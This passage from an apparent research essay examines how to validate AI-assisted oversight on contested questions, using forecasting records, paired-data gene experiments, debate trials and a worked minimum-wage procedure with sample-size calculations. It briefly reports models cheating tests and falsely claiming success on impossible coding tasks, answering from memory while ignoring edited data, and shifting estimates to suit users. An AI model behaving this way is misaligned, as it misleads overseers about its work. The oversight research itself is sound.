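A defender of stand-in questions can accept all this and still argue that researchers can measure how a skill weakens between different kinds of answerable question. Forecasting is a good area in which to measure this. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

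However, AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasts may not do well on related questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many policy questions are conditional, or are about what a decision would cause, which is even harder to forecast.

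Nobody can rerun an election to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which gives them known answers to causal questions. Applying the results to real politics requires the further assumption that they transfer.

### Forecasts scored after the fact

Questions that have since been settled are closer to contested ones, because informed people disagreed about them at the time. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts about AI against the previous 18 months of progress.

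| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
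| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, so their skill on one kind of question seems not to have carried over to another.

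The evidence is weaker than the number of misses makes it seem. AI as a whole progressed faster than expected, and that one surprise could explain most of the misses. According to Alexander, some experts don't think the forecasters' record on AI needs a special explanation. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, although the list includes several of Todd's own mistakes.

The same record includes a case where skill carried over better than expected. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights, and partly for that reason gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because people can check a proof once an AI has found it.

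Settled questions can also mislead researchers if the AI's training data includes the answers. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. Researchers would have more such research to draw on if they tested older models, but those models would be less like the systems that overseers now have to check.

For any of these sources, researchers could start with questions very unlike contested ones and gradually move to more similar ones. Suppose a procedure improves accuracy by 15 percentage points on factual questions, 8 points on questions of interpretation and 1 point on questions that specialists disagreed on until recently. Researchers would then have little reason to expect much benefit on questions that specialists still disagree on. If the gain stayed near 15 points across all three kinds of question, the second premise would be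 much more plausible.

### Whether the AI behaves alike

An AI can behave differently on two questions that are equally hard for a judge. Bowkis and colleagues report that cheating and overclaiming seem to get worse on harder tasks. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. An AI that must give a firm answer to an unanswerable question is in a similar position, because it can only appear to succeed. Stand-in questions always have an answer, so an AI may not show this behaviour on them.

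Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment gave an early sign of such a difference. Participants found the AI helpful on factual questions about the stories, but thought it invented more details when a question was open to interpretation.

Memory may cause another difference. An AI can sometimes recall the answer to a stand-in question from its training data, but no accepted answer to a contested question exists for it to recall. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured this effect with paired data. They took 18 questions about the activity of genes in individual cells and edited each dataset in three ways:

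- In the control version, they shuffled and relabelled the data without changing what the data supported.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence needed to answer the question.
- In the flipped version, they changed the data to support a different answer.

A calculation chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had worked. AI systems built on Claude answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly without any data. In just 41% of cases, they answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing and followed the data when the researchers flipped them.

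In one case, the researchers deleted the gene that identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, from the data and then asked the AI which gene identified them. The AI noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks. With the flipped data, an AI that correctly followed the new evidence would have scored zero because the benchmark's answer key hadn't changed.

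When the researchers hid the names of the genes in ten tasks, the share of runs in which the AI followed flipped data rose from 58% to 93%. The AI could evidently analyse the data, but seems to have relied on memory when it recognised a gene. Judges who learned to trust the AI on such questions would be trusting its memory as well as its analysis, but only its analysis could help them on a contested question.

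Zhang and Li also prove that a single run can't show whether an answer depended on the data. Two AI systems could produce identical analyses and answers from the original data, even though only one would change its answer if the data changed. A reader couldn't tell which one by reading their reasoning more carefully.

Paired data are especially valuable because overseers can also use them on contested questions. Suppose an AI has 20 studies of whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and concludes from them that it does. An overseer can reverse the results in a copy of the studies and ask the AI again what they show. The overseer doesn't need to know the true effect of the minimum wage to know that the AI's summary should reverse too.

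Zhang and Li use a similar check, which they call *transform consistency*, on made-up genetics problems. They edit the data and compare the AI's new answer with what its first answer should become after the same edit. The check measures whether the AI responds to evidence, so an AI can pass even if its first answer was wrong. The question should also be about what the supplied studies show. If it were about the world in general, a sensible analyst might distrust 20 studies that contradicted everything else on the subject.

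### Whether the answer key is right

Answer keys contain mistakes. Zhang and Li dropped four of their 22 original questions because the data didn't support the benchmark's answer. The fact-checkers who reviewed *NewsBench* also found many cases in which the AI judge disagreed with the experts for good reason.

Random mistakes in an answer key make a good procedure look less useful than it is. If the key is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and a procedure raises judges' true accuracy from 60% to 70%, their measured accuracy will rise from 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) to 66%. The procedure will still appear to help, but by 8 percentage points instead of 10.

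Mistakes that the key shares with the AI are more dangerous. If both contain the same popular misconception, a procedure that makes judges defer to the AI will raise the judges' scores on those questions while making their beliefs less accurate. Correcting a sample of the key's answers may reveal this if the correctors use evidence that neither the AI nor the original experts relied on.

Another problem arises when the answer key is the consensus of experts and the judges reject that consensus. In the COVID-19 debates, experts had checked the claims against journal articles, and half of the judges were sceptics. A sceptic could object that Rahman and colleagues measured how well debate persuades people to accept the official view. The judges' improved accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, because the researchers measured accuracy against the disputed key.

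Despite this objection, people with good independent reasons to trust the journal articles can treat the result as evidence about accuracy, though they shouldn't expect a sceptic to agree. The key also didn't simply reward mainstream views, since the sceptics started out almost as accurate as the other judges.

In a better experiment, people from both sides would review the answer key before any debates took place. The experimenters would report results separately for the claims whose answers both sides accepted and for the disputed ones. Suppose debate improved sceptics' accuracy by 10 percentage points on both sets. It would have helped them on the agreed claims by their own standards, which would give them some reason to trust it on the disputed ones. If accuracy instead rose by 14 points on the disputed claims and not at all on the agreed ones, the sceptics' complaint would be much stronger.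 The two sets would need to be about equally difficult, because judges can't improve much on claims they already get right.

Both sides might also accept the outcome of a dated forecast, even if they disagreed about everything else. Suppose that in early 2025 a judge expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem within two years. Measured against the median AI researcher's estimate of 2054, the judge would have looked badly wrong, and a procedure that moved the judge towards 2054 would have seemed to improve accuracy. But it would have moved the judge further from what happened. Researchers could check for this problem by testing procedures on old disputes, using judges and AI systems that don't know the outcome. They would have to include disputes where the consensus proved right as well as ones where it proved wrong, or the test would favour any procedure that made people distrust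 experts.

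## A procedure for one contested question, and how to validate it

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment among low-paid workers. Economists have disagreed about this for decades, so an overseer who graded the answer against one camp's view would learn only whether the AI agreed with that camp. The overseer could instead split the question into parts, have AI systems on each side say what would change their answers, let judges with opposite views read both sides, combine the judges' probabilities, and publish any remaining disagreement. This proposal draws on evidence about separate methods, and nobody has tested the steps together.

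### What the economists disagree about

In the ordinary supply-and-demand model, employers hire fewer people when labour costs more. Some economists reply that many employers have enough market power to underpay their workers. In that case, a higher minimum wage could raise pay and reduce quitting without reducing jobs.

In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, the economist Arindrajit Dube compared 30 American states that raised their minimum wage after 2013 with 20 that stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown 7.7% more in the states that raised it, and restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3% more. Given the margin of error, the data fit anything from a 3.0% loss to a 3.6% gain in jobs per resident.

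*Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) re-examines 138 state minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016. Dube and three colleagues found in 2019 that these increases caused no overall loss of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that this result depends on a few choices, including how to measure employment and whether to give big states more weight than small ones.

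| Estimated change in total employment | Big states count for more | All states count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs divided by current population | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Jobs divided by a fixed population | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| Number of jobs (log scale) | −0.5% | −1.4% |

The estimates in the top row weren't statistically different from zero. The others were, although the −0.5% only met a looser standard than usual.

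Both ways of treating population have a drawback. If a higher minimum wage makes people leave a state, dividing by the current population hides some of the lost jobs. If people leave because of housing costs, using a fixed population counts the resulting drop in employment as an effect of the minimum wage. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) adds that employment may already have been falling before the increases took effect, and that the economist Jonathan Roth thinks this problem could be bigger than the paper's charts imply.

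The figures in the table also include better-paid workers. About 0.8 percentage points of the 1.3% loss came from jobs that paid at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez think a higher minimum wage closes some businesses, so better-paid workers would lose their jobs too. A critic could answer that if well-paid jobs disappeared, something else was probably wrong with those states' economies.

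### Splitting the question

The overseer should begin with the conceptual part, because the answer may depend on what "moderate" means. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes*, Clemens and Strain (2024) follow an analysis plan they committed to in January 2017, before the data existed. They report that large rises reduced employment among people with little experience and education by just over 2.5 percentage points. Smaller rises, which roughly kept pace with typical wages, had an average effect close to zero. San Diego Voice & Viewpoint reports that Jonathan Meer, whose research found job losses in California, also thinks that fairly small rises probably don't eliminate many jobs in the short run.

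"Reduces" is just as ambiguous. Economists often measure the effect with the *own-wage elasticity*, the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average pay. *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024) found a median of −0.13 in 72 published studies, meaning job losses cancelled about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. According to UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026), David Neumark and Peter Shirley found that most American studies show a loss of employment. Both findings can be true if most studies find a loss and the typical loss is small.

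"Employment" could mean the number of jobs or the hours worked. Dube acknowledges that his comparison of states can't show changes in hours. The Washington Free Beacon's *Minimum Wage Hurts Poor Workers, New Study Finds* describes a 2026 paper that found that low-wage workers lost jobs, hours and earnings.

After settling the definitions, the overseer can ask the factual question of whether a 10% rise will cut the number of jobs paying less than $5 above the new minimum by more than 1% within three years. The 138 increases averaged a little over 8%, so it is reasonable to call 10% moderate. The value question is how many lost jobs, if any, are acceptable in exchange for higher pay. An elasticity of −0.13 means that low-paid workers as a group earn more, but the people who lose their jobs don't get the raise.

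An AI tool could help to show which part people disagree about. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built a system in which people and an AI edit the same map of an argument. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's six parts, shown here with Dube's comparison of states:

- **Claim:** raising the minimum wage didn't noticeably reduce restaurant jobs.
- **Grounds** (the evidence): jobs per resident changed by about the same amount in both groups of states.
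- **Warrant** (why the evidence matters): without the rises, the two groups would have followed the same path.
- **Backing** (support for the warrant): neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border show a similar result.
- **Qualifier** (a limit on the claim): it covers only rises of the size that states have tried.
- **Rebuttal** (what would defeat the claim): the rises drove people out of those states.

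Someone can accept the evidence on this map and still reject the claim because of the rebuttal. The AI can suggest changes, but only a person can add them to the map. Vink and colleagues tried the system with four professionals. They learned how the professionals used it, but not whether it made their conclusions more accurate.

The evidence for splitting a question is weak. In the adversarial collaboration on political rigidity, agreeing on one narrow measure left the two camps with less to argue about, but no experiment has tested whether splitting makes judges more accurate. The most likely failure is that whoever writes the definitions decides the answer, so each side should be free to add a definition, and the overseer should report the answer under each one.

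### Stating in advance what would change each answer

Next, the overseer assigns one AI system to argue that raising the minimum wage causes job losses and another to argue that it doesn't. Before seeing any new evidence, each system gives a probability that it does and states how much particular findings would change that probability. For example, both could specify how much they would update on finding out whether low-paid workers leave a state after its minimum wage rises. The numbers below are invented.

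| Chance of losing more than 1% of low-paid jobs | AI on the job-loss side | AI on the other side | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| If records show that low-paid workers leave | 85% | 40% | 45 |
| If records show that they don't | 60% | 15% | 45 |

The overseer can check these statements before the result arrives. If the AI on the job-loss side thinks there is a 60% chance that the workers leave, its two future probabilities average 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%, which matches its current probability. The other AI thinks there is a 20% chance that they leave, and its future probabilities average 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. After the result, the overseer can compare each system's new probability with the one it stated in advance.

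Adversarial collaborations between scientists moderately support using this step to get fairer tests, but not to make people more accurate or bring them much closer together. In the project on AI risk, the METR question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Advance commitments don't guarantee a clear result either. Clemens and Strain note that a 2022 study of city minimum wages followed a plan fixed in advance and found no strong evidence for either side.

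Researchers have begun to automate the process. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) assigned AI agents to three rival theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents turned their theories into working models and proposed experiments for which the models would make different predictions. The system chose the most informative experiment, recorded every prediction, and updated the theories' probabilities based on the result.

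The experiments were simulations, so the researchers knew which theory had produced the data. When the data had no noise, the system identified the theory every time. But when more than 10% of the simulated answers were random, it could no longer identify the theory that people learn rules and memorise the exceptions. The researchers suspect that the AI was better at writing models for the other two theories. Employment data are also very noisy, and an AI could make a stronger case for one side of the minimum-wage dispute because it understands that side better.

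The most likely failure, though, is that the AI's commitment doesn't constrain its later judgment. The AI may already know the result from its training data, or may ignore its earlier statement once the result is known. The findings should come from data that nobody has analysed yet, and economists from each camp should check that the AI has represented their views fairly. A separate AI that doesn't know what either side hopes to find should run the analysis, since Allen and Peterson found that models changed their estimates to suit the user.

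### Letting opposed judges read both sides

The overseer then recruits equal numbers of judges who expect job losses and judges who don't. The judges record their probabilities before and after a debate, in sessions like those of Rahman and colleagues, which took about 11 minutes each. They should also explain their final answer in writing, as the judges in that experiment did.

Reading both sides matters because either can seem conclusive alone. In 2024, California raised the minimum wage for fast-food workers from $16 to $20 an hour. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that this cut jobs by about 3.5% after two years in both government data sets they used. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, ran 32 analyses on the same two sources and got own-wage elasticities from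 −0.29 to +0.26. With a 10% rise in average pay, for example, that range would mean anything from 2.9% fewer jobs to 2.6% more. Judges should see the two results in the same units. They should also see that the minimum wage rose by 25%, which makes this case weak evidence about the effects of a moderate increase.

This step has the most direct support, but the results are mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one AI, though the debate judges had more practice. Carro and colleagues found a significant gain with judges who each took part only once, but their final accuracy was only 58%. Recchia and colleagues found that reading two opposing arguments worsened calibration and did not significantly change overall accuracy.

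The most likely failure is that judges can't tell which side is right about a technical point, such as the population measure, and go back to what they believed before. Keeping turns short and independently checking every figure should help a little.

### Combining the probabilities

A single yes-or-no probability wouldn't distinguish a tiny loss of jobs from a disastrous one, so the judges should give a probability for each of several outcomes. In this invented example, the judges who began by expecting job losses gave probabilities that added up to 120%.

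| Judges | Loss over 3% | Loss of 1–3% | Change under 1% | Gain over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses, as given | 35% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected losses, corrected | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Expected no losses | 5% | 15% | 65% | 15% |
| Average of the two groups | 17.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 10% |

The correction subtracts 5 points from each outcome. The overseer then averages the two groups with equal weight, so recruiting more people from one group can't change the answer.

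The correction has the firmest support of any step, because it provably can't worsen the Brier score for a complete set of outcomes. But the benefit may be small. In this example, the correction lowers the sum of the squared gaps by just 0.01. Averaging also has good support, although much of its benefit in the British trial came from cancelling out extreme answers.

Averaging can't correct a mistake that the judges share. If both camps read only American research, for example, their average will omit whatever that research missed.

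### Publishing the disagreement

The average in the table is a 45% chance of losing more than 1% of low-paid jobs, but few of the judges may believe that figure. The group that expected losses puts the chance at 70%, and the other group puts it at 20%. The overseer should publish all three figures with the AI's answer, along with the definitions behind them, the findings that would bring the groups closer together, and the value question that no estimate can settle.

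The closest real trial is on a different subject. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) had 13 climate scientists and a Google AI write a report on the stability of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards. Scientists disagree about how stable it is. The group reviewed 79 papers and produced 104 versions of the report in about 46 hours of combined work. The participants estimated that such a task would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

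The scientists kept most of what the AI wrote but contributed 58% of the final text. They noticed that the AI sometimes overlooked caveats and gave way when they pushed back hard, so a report written this way could omit a disagreement because one participant was more insistent. The trial had no comparison group and no measure of accuracy, and the 13 scientists co-wrote the paper. The trial is fair evidence that AI can save time on a contested question, but it provides no evidence about whether the resulting report is right.

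Support for publishing the disagreement is therefore weak. The reason to publish it is that an agreed answer or an average could conceal a dispute, but nobody has shown that readers make better decisions when they see all the figures. Readers may remember only the 45%, or assume that the two camps have equally good evidence because the overseer gave them equal space.

### Popular steps to leave out

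Adding a table from analysis of competing hypotheses, as many overseers would, may not make judgments more accurate. The British analysts who used one were no more accurate than those who didn't, and most trained users didn't follow the method. Asking the two AI systems to agree before the judges see their arguments is also risky, because the system with the right answer may give it up.

Scoring each argument for quality isn't a good substitute for judging the claim. Even if a model always agreed with people about which argument was better, that would only show that it shared their taste in arguments. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) found only partial agreement when they had 12 AI models choose the better of two arguments and compared their choices with people's. The closest model scored 0.493 on a scale where 0 is the agreement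 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which means it made the same choice about 75% of the time if people prefer each argument equally often.

AI models that imitate people from each camp would be cheaper than human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges such personas, the judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But the models could have learned the answers to the COVID-19 claims in training, whereas the minimum wage question has no settled answer to learn.

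General warnings against overconfidence are tempting too, but they would make judges who are already too cautious do worse.

### Mixing in questions with known answers

Nobody can score the judges on the minimum wage question itself, but researchers can give each judge 12 questions in the same format, two contested and ten with answers the researchers know. The judges should know that the set contains tests, but not which questions are tests.

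Five of the ten could be economic questions settled since the AI's training ended, such as whether restaurant employment grew faster in one state than in its neighbour. Official figures can settle that, though they can't show what caused the difference. To test causal questions, researchers could invent data for 50 states, choosing how many jobs the minimum wage destroys in each, and have the two AI systems argue about the effect.

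The other five would be AI answers that economists have checked. Half of the judges would see the sound version of each answer, and half would see a copy with a planted error. In an answer about Dube's research, the error could be giving a margin as 0.33 points instead of 3.3, or describing jobs per resident as the total number of jobs.

Researchers need to record missed errors and false alarms separately. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were right about 71% to 81% of the time when an AI's answer was correct, depending on its length, but only 25% to 54% of the time when it was wrong. If judges accept 76% of correct answers and reject 40% of wrong ones, their accuracy will be 72% when nine out of ten of the AI's answers are correct and 58% when only half are, even though they are equally good at checking in both cases. People did best with answers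 of medium length, which is a reason not to cut the debaters' turns too short.

The researchers should also record:

- each judge's probabilities before and after reading, to calculate Brier scores and separate calibration from resolution
- the error that a judge names when rejecting an answer
- results for each camp, because a gain for one could hide a loss for the other
- the time each judge takes

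They should assign the judges at random to four groups and give them all the same amount of time.

| What the judges have | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The question and ordinary web search, with no AI | Showing whether the procedure helps at all |
| One AI's answer and its reasons | Comparing the procedure with how people normally use AI |
| Arguments from both sides, without advance commitments | Showing whether the commitments add anything |
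| The full procedure | Testing the proposal |

The group with no AI is essential, because a procedure can beat consultancy just by doing less harm. The researchers should also calculate how accurate the judges would have been if they had always accepted the AI's own answer. They should choose one main comparison before they start, and the most useful would be the full procedure against no AI.

### How many judgments the test needs

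A reasonable aim is to distinguish 70% accuracy from 60%, which is about the difference that Rahman and colleagues found. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of independent judgments for each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

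where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With accuracies of 70% and 60%, n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353.

Checking whether one forecaster's 70% claims come true 70% of the time takes only about 90 questions, because it compares one estimate with a fixed number and doesn't require 80% power. Smaller differences take far more judgments to detect, and distinguishing 65% from 60% would require nearly 1,500 per group.

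The number also rises when judges answer several questions, because someone who is careless or well informed on one question will probably be so on the next. Researchers should multiply it by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per judge and ρ is the correlation between one judge's results on different questions. With ten scored questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 670 judgments from 67 people. By the same formula, the 448 debate sessions that Rahman and colleagues collected, at 8.8 per judge, would be worth only about 250 independent ones.

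Four groups of 67 judges would need about 590 hours in total if each judge spent 11 minutes on each of the 12 questions. A government or a large AI company could afford that, but not for every question, so overseers would have to validate the procedure on a class of questions and then apply it within that class.

Comparing the procedure's effect on the two camps requires a larger sample. To detect that it helps one camp 10 points more than the other, researchers would need about 700 independent judgments from each camp in each group.

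Researchers should spread the judgments over as many questions as they can, perhaps a hundred, rather than collect more judgments on the same few. If 350 people all assess one question, the result may depend on something peculiar to it. Giving every group the same questions makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this risk.

### When to abandon the procedure

The procedure may still help even if the result isn't statistically significant. With 353 independent judgments per group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 7 points. If judges who use the procedure do less than 3 points better than those with no AI, the test rules out a benefit of 10 points. The overseer should then abandon the procedure, unless a smaller gain would justify using it and a larger test confirms that gain.

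The overseer should also abandon the procedure if judges accept more false answers with it than without it, even if their overall accuracy improves. Suppose 90% of the AI's answers to the test questions are right. Judges with no AI accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so 69% of their verdicts are correct. Judges who use the procedure accept 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so 80.5% of their verdicts are correct. Accuracy rises by 11.5 points only because the AI is usually right and the judges have become more willing to believe it. On the minimum wage, where nobody knows how often the AI is right, judges using the procedure would be 50% more likely to accept a false answer than judges with no AI.
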